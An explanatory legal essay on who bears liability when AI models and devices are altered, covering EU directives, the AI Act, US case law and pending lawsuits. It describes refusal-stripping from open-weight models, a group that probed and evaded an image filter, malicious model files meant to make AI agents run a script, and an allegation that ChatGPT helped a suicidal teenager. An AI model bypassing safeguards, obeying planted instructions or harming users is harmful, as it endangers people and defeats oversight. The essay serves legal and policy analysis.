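European law makes some of those who modify a product liable as if they had manufactured it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, sets out this rule and replaces a directive from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The old rules continue to cover products placed on the market earlier.

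Member states have until December 9 to put the Directive into national law. Germany's rules take effect that day. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that they cover apps, software and AI systems and let consumers claim for lost data. Until a country has passed its own rules, a person there generally cannot sue a private company under the Directive. These rules should be similar across member states because the Directive lets states depart from it in only a few respects.

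Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove only the damage, the defect and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The European Parliament and Council had AI in mind when they wrote this rule. Their recitals, or explanatory notes, give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

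The Directive also establishes that software is a product in Europe, a question US courts are still debating. This covers software on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, and the recitals give e-books and "mere source code" as examples. A downloadable chatbot that runs on a laptop looks like software. The status of a bare file of weights is less certain, because it does nothing until another program loads it, so a defendant could argue that it is closer to information.

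Claims under the Directive cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data not used for work. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself, so someone secretly filmed through glasses with a disabled light would need to rely on privacy or data protection law, whoever disabled the light. The Directive is more useful, for example, to a person injured after an altered assistant gave dangerous instructions for wiring a heater.

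### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), a person takes on a manufacturer's liability by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then making it available on the market or putting it into service. EU or national product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they do not, a substantial modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the level of risk.

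Stripping a model's refusals plausibly meets both tests. The model now answers questions it used to decline, which changes its performance, and some of those answers make it riskier. But the definition's reference to the manufacturer's risk assessment could help the remover. Developers of open-weight models know that people will strip the refusals, and a careful developer will record this in its risk assessment before release. The developer would then have foreseen the change, so under the definition's wording the change would not be substantial. Releasing the remover from responsibility because the developer was diligent would be a strange outcome, and a court might avoid it by asking whether the developer had foreseen this particular change or only the general possibility.

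Modifiers can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product they did not affect. Suppose a shop buys camera glasses, disables the recording lights and resells them. If a battery then catches fire and burns a customer, the shop can argue that it never touched the battery. The exception is less helpful to someone who alters a model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the file, and a model has no separate component for medical answers that the person could show they left untouched. Ordinary repairers don't need the exception, because the Directive does not apply to repairs that fall short of a substantial modification.

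### Private use and free software

Someone who alters a product only for private use is not liable under these rules. The Directive defines making a product available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting it into service means using it commercially for the first time, before anyone has placed it on the market. An owner who removes a model's refusals and runs it at home neither makes it available nor puts it into service.

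The Directive counts a person who makes a product "for their own use" as a manufacturer, but Article 11 exempts any manufacturer who can prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A visitor hurt by a home-made assistant could still sue the owner under national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

A hobbyist who charges $60 to alter a customer's glasses is a harder case. The fee makes the activity commercial, but the customer already owns the glasses, so a court would have to decide whether returning them counts as supplying a product or only as providing a service. A trader who buys glasses, alters them and sells them in Europe would be in a much weaker position.

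People who publish altered models for free have an additional protection. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to an open repository does not normally count as making it available on the market. The exclusion does not apply if the supplier charges a price, or collects personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a remover who gives the model away but uses it to advertise paid work.

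If a company sells a product containing a free model whose safeguards were removed, the company is liable for the model's defects, but the unpaid person who removed the safeguards is not. This gives companies a reason to check where their models come from. It doesn't help someone injured by a person who downloaded the same file and used it directly, even though whoever removed the safeguards chose the risk just as knowingly in both cases.

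### What stays with the original maker

Under the Directive, as in New York, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from something still within its control, such as its software, a connected service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A manufacturer controls changes it makes or agrees to, and any product for which it can still supply software updates.

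Because Meta can update its glasses, it could be liable if a flaw in their software injured somebody, even if the flaw arrived in an update years after the sale. An owner's failure to install an update that Meta supplied would not make Meta liable. Read literally, the definition of control could mean that a connected device is never outside its manufacturer's control, in which case nobody who altered one would be treated as its manufacturer. The recitals support a narrower reading, under which the question is whether the modification itself was outside the manufacturer's control.

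For open-weight models, the licence may matter more than updates. A manufacturer controls any modification it "authorises or consents to", and OpenAI's licence for gpt-oss-120b arguably permits the removal of safeguards. If it does, a person who strips the model's refusals acts within OpenAI's control and would not become a manufacturer, and OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later. OpenAI could answer that a general permission to modify is not consent to removing safeguards. The open-source exclusion would apply if OpenAI released the model outside any commercial activity. A developer whose licence forbids removing safeguards has a simpler defence, even if it can rarely enforce the ban.

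The Directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift blame onto someone who removes a safeguard. If the original product was defective and a third party's act contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount, though it can then try to recover some of the money from the third party under national law. In *Robinson*, by contrast, the jury divided responsibility between the manufacturer and the company that cut the hole. Under the Directive, a court may still reduce the award if the injured person was partly to blame, as an owner hurt by their own tampering might be.

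### Modifiers under the AI Act

Product liability rules apply after an injury, whereas the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties beforehand, such as testing and documentation. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", which is broadly the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that supply the EU market even if they are based elsewhere, so someone who removes a safeguard is not automatically exempt because they are outside the EU.

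Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system, with a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. High-risk systems include AI for hiring and law enforcement. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* shows that the article covers distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. Deployers are people or bodies that use a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

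Stripping refusals from a general chatbot doesn't usually trigger the rules for high-risk systems. The chatbot was not high-risk before, and removing its refusals does not turn it into a tool for screening job applicants. The result would be different if a recruitment company disabled a safeguard in its hiring software and sold the new version.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the three triggers in Article 25 unchanged but set out what the old provider owes the new one, including technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The old provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems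 and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The same amendments banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. It covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably produce it without "significant technical modification". A company that strips the safeguards from an image generator and markets it to produce such material would violate the ban.

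The wording also helps divide responsibility between providers and the people who remove safeguards. If users can get past a safeguard with a simple trick, the provider may have broken the law by relying on it. If getting past it requires significant technical changes, the provider has a better defence. The European Parliament and Council did not say how this applies to a change that takes expertise to develop but that anyone can make with a free tool. The ban on use also covers deployers who get around a safeguard to make the forbidden images. It does not appear to cover private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes them, so prosecutors would need other criminal laws.

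### The one-third rule

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. European Commission guidelines (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission assumes it does when the modifier uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

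A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. Regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the rule applies only to outside modifiers. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue.

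If a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, an outsider who modifies it becomes the provider of a new model only by using more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To estimate how far removing refusals is from that threshold, one can multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six, a common approximation for training compute. The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations each weight takes part in per token when the model processes the text, plus about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that weight.

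If somebody fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels, the training takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 6 × 10¹⁸ in total. That is about 550,000 times less than the threshold at which the remover would become a provider. Reaching the threshold would take more than 5 trillion tokens. Even if removing refusals took a thousand times more text, the remover would use less than 1 percent of the threshold amount. Methods that edit the weights directly can involve little or no training, so a rule based on training compute hardly applies to them.

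The remover therefore avoids the duties of a general-purpose model provider, however dangerous the altered model is. Those duties would be fairly light in most cases anyway. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier who does count as a provider must supply documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy, and only for the computing and data they added. But if the model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

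The one-third rule makes sense for finding companies that have more or less built a new model on top of an old one, but it is a poor way to find people who have removed safeguards, because a small amount of computing can greatly change what a model will do. The Commission could instead ask whether a modification disables the original provider's safety measures. That test would cover people who strip refusals, but also a firm whose model loses some refusals while being fine-tuned for legal drafting. To spare that firm, the rule would have to depend on what the modifier intended or knew, which is harder to establish than how much computing they used.

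## The case for holding makers responsible for foreseeable removal

A company that publishes a model's weights can be nearly certain that somebody will upload a version without the refusals, because people have already done this to thousands of models. The tools are free and their developers advertise them. People who would hold makers responsible argue that removal is therefore an ordinary use of the product, and that makers should design for it as carmakers design for crashes. Since the late 1960s, US courts have expected carmakers to protect people in crashes, even though crashing is not a car's intended use.

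Publishing a model's weights for free can also win its developer attention and bring programmers to its paid services, while misuse harms people who may get nothing from the release. A company that had to pay for that harm would have a reason to estimate it before publishing.

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That principle could support suing the remover, who could have left the safeguard alone at no expense, but the threat of a lawsuit only deters people a court can reach, and many removers are anonymous or abroad. The developer is usually easy to find, and only the developer can retrain the original model before release or hold it back. It makes one release decision for all later users and can't recall the weights if that decision is bad.

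The argument also applies to devices. Someone who was filmed before Meta's July 2026 update by glasses with a disabled light could argue that Meta should have fixed its camera lock sooner. US evidence rules usually stop plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, but plaintiffs may use it to show that a fix was feasible if the maker disputes that.

### Limits on the modification defence

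The main legal obstacle is the modification defence, which in New York can protect a maker from liability even for changes it foresaw. New York's highest court has since limited the defence, and New Jersey's highest court has rejected New York's version.

The New York Court of Appeals found one limit in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986). A forklift accident had left Lopez quadriplegic. Clark Equipment had built the forklift with a removable overhead guard, and nobody had put it back on. According to a dissent in the lower court, Lopez argued that Clark had made the guard removable to make the forklift more versatile, and should have foreseen that workers would not always reattach it. Clark could have fitted an interlock that kept the lift below the operator's head whenever the guard was off. The Court of Appeals saw evidence that the forklift was "purposefully manufactured to permit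 its use without the safety guard". It let the case go to trial without deciding whether Clark was liable.

An injured person could cite *Lopez* against a developer that advertises its model as easy to customise. The comparison works best for a filter published as a separate program alongside the weights. Like the forklift's guard, the filter comes off without damaging anything, and the model runs without it. Refusals trained into the weights are more like the gate in *Robinson*, because removing them means altering the model itself.

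Lower courts have also read *Lopez* narrowly. In *Darsan v. Guncalito Corp* (1989), the New York Appellate Division disagreed with a trial judge who had ruled out the modification defence because a grinder came with a removable guard. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would therefore want evidence that the developer meant people to use the model without its safeguards, since a general permission to modify the weights might not be enough.

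New York also lets some injured people sue for failure to warn even when the modification defence defeats their design claim. The New York Court of Appeals established this in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998). Luis Liriano had lost his hand at work in a meat grinder that Hobart sold with a guard, which somebody had removed before the accident. A manufacturer must warn about unintended uses that it can reasonably foresee, and a warning costs much less than a machine nobody can tamper with.

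The court left a federal appeals court to decide whether Hobart was liable on the facts. The appeals court ruled for Liriano, reasoning that a user may not know that a guard exists even if everyone can see that a meat grinder is dangerous (Bowbeer and Killoran, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*). The jury had assigned 5 percent of the liability to Hobart and 95 percent to the employer, and a later jury found Liriano one-third responsible. Hobart's knowledge also mattered. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999), the New York Appellate Division refused to apply *Liriano* to a worker hurt through a makeshift opening in a gear cover, and pointed out that Hobart had known its customers routinely modified their grinders.

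Developers of open-weight models know that users remove safeguards, just as Hobart knew that users removed the guards from its meat grinders. A warning would be most useful to someone who removes safeguards by accident, such as a clinic that fine-tunes a model to take notes. The developer could tell the clinic that fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals and advise it to retest them afterwards. If the developer gave no warning and a patient was hurt, the patient would have a plausible claim under *Liriano*. A warning does little about deliberate removal, because the remover already knows what is missing, and the victim of a fraud committed with the altered model would never have seen the warning.

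### Foreseeable changes in New Jersey

The Supreme Court of New Jersey went further in *Brown v. United States Stove Co.* (1984). Fred Brown was standing near a gas heater in a salvage-yard garage when it flared up and set his clothes on fire. About fifteen years earlier, his employer had removed the devices that shut the heater off when the gas pressure rose too high. At the time of the accident, the heater was running at roughly 100 times the pressure its designers intended.

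The court rejected *Robinson* and held that a manufacturer can be liable for a design that fails to prevent a foreseeable alteration. The test is objective and depends on what a manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated from the industry's general experience when it made the product. Remote possibilities don't count. United States Stove had searched complaints going back to the 1950s and found no report of such a change, but the court said this showed only what the company itself knew. Brown's expert had testified that abuse of these heaters was common knowledge in the gas industry, and a jury could have believed him.

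The court cited other cases that took a similar view of foreseeable changes, including a 1972 California appeal decision. That decision could matter because plaintiffs filed the two AI lawsuits described below in California.

Besides foreseeability, Brown had to prove that the design was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing his injury. The defect did not have to be the only cause, so the employer's misconduct did not automatically excuse the manufacturer. But the majority found that the evidence on causation left nothing for a jury to decide, and United States Stove won. Justice Schreiber concurred in the result in *Brown v. United States Stove Co*, but thought that the company had owed Brown no duty.

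An AI developer would struggle to deny that it could foresee users removing its model's refusals. Under *Brown*, though, an injured person would still have to identify a flaw in the original model and connect it to the injury, and the developer would probably focus its defence on those two points.

### What a safer open-weight model would be

Many US courts ask whether the maker left out a reasonable alternative design. In the version set out by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises US law, a design is defective if two things are true:

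1. A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk of harm.
2. Leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

Courts weigh the safety gained against the cost of the alternative design and any loss of usefulness. California also lets the plaintiff show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

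The alternative designs in the machine cases were cheap. Judge Fuchsberg's $200 control would have added less than 1 percent to the price of Reed-Prentice's $28,000 machine. Brown's expert proposed fastening the heater's safety devices with a left-handed thread, which ordinary fittings don't match. He said the thread would have cost "a few pennies" more and made the heater much harder to alter.

An employee of United States Stove replied that left-handed devices weren't available and that repairers wouldn't stock them. Owners would have to order parts from the factory, which would make repairs slower and more expensive. The same conflict arises with AI models. A model that nobody could retrain would keep its refusals, but the clinic couldn't adapt it for taking notes. A court that required such a design would take away much of what the owner-modification camp wants to protect.

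Making a safeguard harder to remove does more good on a heater than on an open-weight model. Someone has to alter each heater individually, so a design that defeats 99 owners in 100 protects nearly all the heaters. If 99 people in 100 fail to strip a model's refusals, the one who succeeds can upload the altered model for everyone else. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to defeat the most skilled person willing to remove it and share the result, or at least make the altered copy less useful.

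Developers could filter dangerous material out of the training data, publish a smaller or less capable model, or give trusted researchers access first. How well filtering and the more resistant forms of refusal training hold up is a technical question. But a plaintiff would need an alternative that was feasible when the developer released the model, so a technique published a year later would not help much.

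Another proposal is to keep the model on the company's own servers, where people can't edit the weights. Some companies already offer both hosted and open-weight models. The developer can answer that a hosted model is a different product, just as a car is different from a motorcycle, and courts don't usually require motorcycle makers to sell cars. People download models to keep their data private, work offline and make changes, and a hosted service takes away much of that. The developer has the better argument, and if courts accept it, many claims over deliberately altered models will fail unless the plaintiff can name a safer model that people could still download.

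New Jersey's 1987 product liability statute generally protects a maker when no practical alternative existed, but not when the product is egregiously unsafe, has little or no usefulness, and either carries risks ordinary users would not know about or threatens serious injury to other people. A general-purpose chatbot is far too useful to fall under this exception, though an image generator built mainly to undress people in photographs might.

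### The suit against Stability AI

Plaintiffs in a pending class action say that one developer released a safer design and then abandoned it. Three girls from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in March 2026, alleging that its image tools turned real photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. On July 14 they amended the complaint to add two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generators.

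Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the claims against Stability come from the three original plaintiffs, who allege that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image tools. Stability publishes its models' weights, and they blame the company for what others built with them. The claims about Grok don't depend on anyone having altered a model, because SpaceXAI runs Grok itself.

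The dispute with Stability concerns Stable Diffusion 2, which the company released in November 2022. Stability said at the time that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data to limit the model's ability to produce abuse material. Some users were angry, and one called the change censorship. Researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions later found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual and other explicit images.

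The plaintiffs allege that Stability removed the stronger protections to win users back. Their lawyer, Annika Martin, told NPR that the company had known how to stop the misuse and "chose not to for profit". According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs say in their complaint that Stability knew its models "would foreseeably be used" to make abuse material unless it built in safeguards. Martin's law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says the company also trained early versions on a dataset known to contain such material.

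Stability told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong". The company said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen them. The account of its motives comes from the plaintiffs, not from a court. The drop in popularity and the later rise in explicit output are consistent with that account, but a company can loosen a filter for other reasons, such as complaints that the model had become bad at drawing people.

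If the allegations are true, Stable Diffusion 2 is unusually good evidence of an alternative design. Stability could hardly argue that filtering was impossible, because it had already released a filtered model. It could argue that the filtered model was less useful and cite the poor reception as proof. A court would then have to ask what users had lost. Damage to ordinary portraits would be a real loss to weigh against safety, but the court should give the loss little weight if users mainly missed making sexual images of real people without their consent.

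The plaintiffs will also need to connect the app to a particular model version. If the app's makers used a version older than Stable Diffusion 2, the alleged rollback can't have caused the harm, because the older weights were already public. The plaintiffs could still rely on the claim about early training data. CyberScoop reports that Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a filter meant to block abuse material, but that explicit images in the training data made it easier for others to build versions that bypassed it. This is close to the argument in *Brown* that the design made a foreseeable alteration too easy.

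Lieff Cabraser's original *Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists what it calls industry-standard precautions against such images, including filtering training data, outside testing before release, checking prompts and finished images, and reporting to the authorities. The lawyers wrote the list with xAI in mind, and many of the precautions work only if the company runs the model. Once someone has downloaded Stable Diffusion, Stability can't check their prompts or report what they make. The plaintiffs therefore have to rely mostly on choices Stability made before release to show what it should have done differently.

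### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a California student who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him. Raine was using OpenAI's hosted chatbot as the company supplied it, so the case concerns how an intact safeguard performed.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. Carrier Management reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to the filing, Raine told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it, and the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and bypassed its safety measures, which its terms prohibit.

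The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If the chatbot kept a conversation going after the danger was clear, the family can argue that the safeguard failed and that the teenager did not circumvent anything.

The misuse argument also matters for altered products, because the court in *Brown* treated foreseeable misuse and foreseeable alteration alike. If a California court required developers to plan for users who persuade a model to drop a refusal, plaintiffs could cite the decision against a developer whose model people alter to remove its refusals. But OpenAI kept control of ChatGPT and could change it for every user at once. After the family sued, it announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. The publisher of an open-weight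 model can't change copies people have already downloaded, so a ruling against OpenAI would apply to that publisher only in part.

In an order of February 3, 2026, reproduced in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the case with other California suits over ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) adds that he paused them until a trial judge took over. At a hearing on July 24, plaintiffs' lawyers said the roughly two dozen suits could grow to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The judge was still planning how the cases should proceed.

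Neither step decided whether OpenAI was responsible for Raine's death. An April 2026 ruling in a separate federal case, about a man who killed his mother and himself, also left OpenAI's responsibility undecided. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company in October.

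### Legislation

Congress could settle some of this without waiting for the courts. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, the federal product liability bill mentioned earlier. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

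That would remove the argument that a model is not a product. The dispute over alternative designs would remain, and judges would still have to decide what a developer owes someone hurt by an altered copy. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin, who did not seek re-election, leaves the Senate that day, so any new attempt would need another lead sponsor alongside Hawley.

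California's AB 316, a narrower law in force since January 1, 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because the law covers people who modify AI, it also applies to someone who strips a model's refusals. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another person, so a developer can argue that whoever removed the safeguards is responsible.

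### The objection that liability would end open release

Developers of open-weight models cannot control how many people use their files or what those people do with them. The objection is that if developers had to pay for every resulting injury, no sensible company would publish weights again. Researchers would lose models they can examine without a company's permission, and people who want a private assistant at home would have fewer choices.

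The alternative-design test reduces this danger. If no downloadable model could have kept its refusals, and courts treat a hosted model as a different product, a claim that the developer should have made the refusals permanent will fail. That leaves claims about precautions the developer could have taken while still publishing the model, such as warning people who fine-tune it or keeping a filter the developer had already shown to work. The developer could also have tested a stripped copy before release. OpenAI did a version of this with gpt-oss-120b, which it fine-tuned for harmful purposes to see how dangerous an altered copy might become.

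Strict product liability also generally applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby would normally face only a negligence claim. A company that charges nothing isn't automatically exempt, since a business that gives products away to promote itself can still count as a distributor.

Developers can reply that a lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who wins. Judges send close questions about risk and usefulness to juries, and a company can't know in advance which precautions a jury will think reasonable. A large company can cope with that uncertainty more easily than a start-up or a university. Legislators could reduce it by protecting developers who run specified tests and publish the results, though the tests would need regular updating as removal methods improve.

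The objection is correct for some models. Suppose a developer removes the safeguards from a copy of its model before release and finds that the copy gives amateurs serious help in making a biological weapon. If retraining doesn't solve the problem, the only adequate precaution is to keep the weights private. A liability rule strong enough to make the developer do so would end open release for that model, and supporters of maker liability would consider that a success.

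US liability would also put more pressure on American developers than on foreign ones. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish some of the most widely used open-weight models from China. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits, but collecting damages from a company with few American assets would still be hard. If OpenAI stopped publishing weights and the Chinese companies didn't, people could still download a model without refusals.

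## The case for restricting removal tools and altered models

Making developers liable does little about a model that a foreign company has already published. Some people therefore want the law to target those who supply removal tools or share altered models. Few chatbot users know how to change a model's weights, but anyone can download an altered model. There are also far fewer suppliers than users, and suppliers have to advertise if they want people to find them.

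Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, described the altered models on Hugging Face to Stokel-Walker as "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but sharing ready-made copies publicly offers stripped models to everyone. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of such copies in 30 days. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run the malicious services they sell on uncensored models.

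People who download these files also put themselves at risk. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that security analysts at Malspark found malicious files in five Hugging Face repositories, at least four of which advertised a model without refusals. Two repositories contained a Windows trojan, and the other three had files designed to make AI agents download and run a script.

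This argument is weaker now that removing refusals has become easy. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once took a senior data scientist at a leading lab and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. According to Michigan Public, it can take as little as a few minutes. If hosting sites deleted every altered model but kept the removal tools available, many users could soon make their own altered models. A restriction on altered models would therefore have to cover the tools too.

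### Defeat devices and the Clean Air Act

US law has long restricted one kind of removal tool, the defeat device, which is a part or piece of software that disables a vehicle's emission controls. The user is often a diesel truck owner who wants more power or wants to avoid an expensive repair. The Clean Air Act has separate rules for removing the controls and for supplying the means to do it. It bars anyone from "knowingly" removing or disabling an emission control after the vehicle has reached its buyer. It also bars anyone from making, selling, offering or installing a part if a principal effect of the part is to defeat such a control and the person "knows or should know" that customers will use it that way.

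The phrases "should know" and "principal effect" would both be useful in a law about AI. Under a "should know" standard, a seller can't escape liability by printing a disclaimer. The "principal effect" test exempts ordinary tools. A wrench can remove a catalytic converter, for example, but that isn't a principal effect of a wrench. By the same test, a program written to strip refusals would be illegal, while the general fine-tuning software that a clinic uses would not. Section 1201's ban on supplying circumvention tools makes a similar distinction, but it protects only copyright locks.

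An altered model fits this wording less easily because it is more like a truck whose controls have already been removed than like a part. To cover altered models, a legislature would have to name them separately.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the Clean Air Act protects equipment that federal regulations require, while no federal rule requires a chatbot to refuse anything. A ban on stripping refusals would therefore enforce whatever refusals each developer had chosen. If one company published a model that it never trained to refuse, and a hobbyist stripped another company's model until it behaved the same way, only the hobbyist's version would be illegal, although both would be equally dangerous. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to decide which safeguards a model must have before banning their removal.

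### Label laws in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio those systems produce. The label identifies the company and the system, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't require such labels in text, so it has little bearing on chatbot refusals.

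If the company licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the labelling working. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

Revoking a licence works for a business customer with a contract and an account that the company can close, but it works badly for open weights. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, is irrevocable, so a developer who released an image generator under it could not revoke the licence.

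AB 853, a 2025 amendment, adds duties for hosting sites. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers model weights or source code for download may not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required labels. A site like Hugging Face would have to take down an image generator once it knew that someone had stripped out the labelling. Because the duty depends on what a site knows, sites have little reason to test the files they host.

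Article 10 of China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, prohibits any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels on AI-generated content, and from supplying tools or services that help others do so. Because of the word "maliciously", someone who accidentally removes a label by cropping a picture may not be covered, but officials have considerable discretion in applying the rule. A provider may supply content without a visible label at a user's request if it explains the user's duty to label the content and keeps a record for at least six months.

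### Tools made for abuse images

The UK and Minnesota have each targeted tools with a particular harmful use, whether or not the tools ever had safeguards. The British offence, introduced in the government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill, covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

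The word "adapted" extends the offence to a person who trains an ordinary image generator on abuse material, and to someone who merely keeps the resulting model on a laptop. The original developer does not commit the offence, because the generator was not made to produce abuse images. A person who strips all the refusals from a general model does not commit it either, unless prosecutors can show that the person was adapting the model to make such images.

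Minnesota's law, which Lieff Cabraser (2026) mentions in connection with its lawsuit against xAI, bans "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. A version that legislators debated in 2025 would have required operators to block Minnesota users or face civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Such a penalty is practical against an operator with a website and a payment page, but not against an anonymous person who uploads free weights.

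Laws of this kind avoid the problem of the two identical models because they treat a tool built for abuse the same way whether somebody removed its safeguards or designed it without them. They are also narrow, because a chatbot without refusals can help with crime novels as well as fraud, malware and explosives, so its publisher can always point to a lawful purpose.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

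Where no specific law exists, a company can try to use existing ones. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and in February 2025 it named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and describes creators who wrote the tools, providers who modified and supplied them, often at different prices for different levels of service, and users who made images with them. This structure supports the argument for acting against suppliers, since a few people equipped everyone else.

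According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's servers. Its software tried to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts and reported when the content filter had rejected a request, which helped the group work out how to get around the filter. Microsoft alleges the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

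Microsoft brought claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1201's bans on circumvention and on supplying tools for it, trademark law and the federal racketeering statute, plus two claims under Virginia law. The trademark claim arose because the images carried hidden data containing Microsoft's name. For the circumvention, the company sought either its actual damages or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It sought the same again for supplying the tools.

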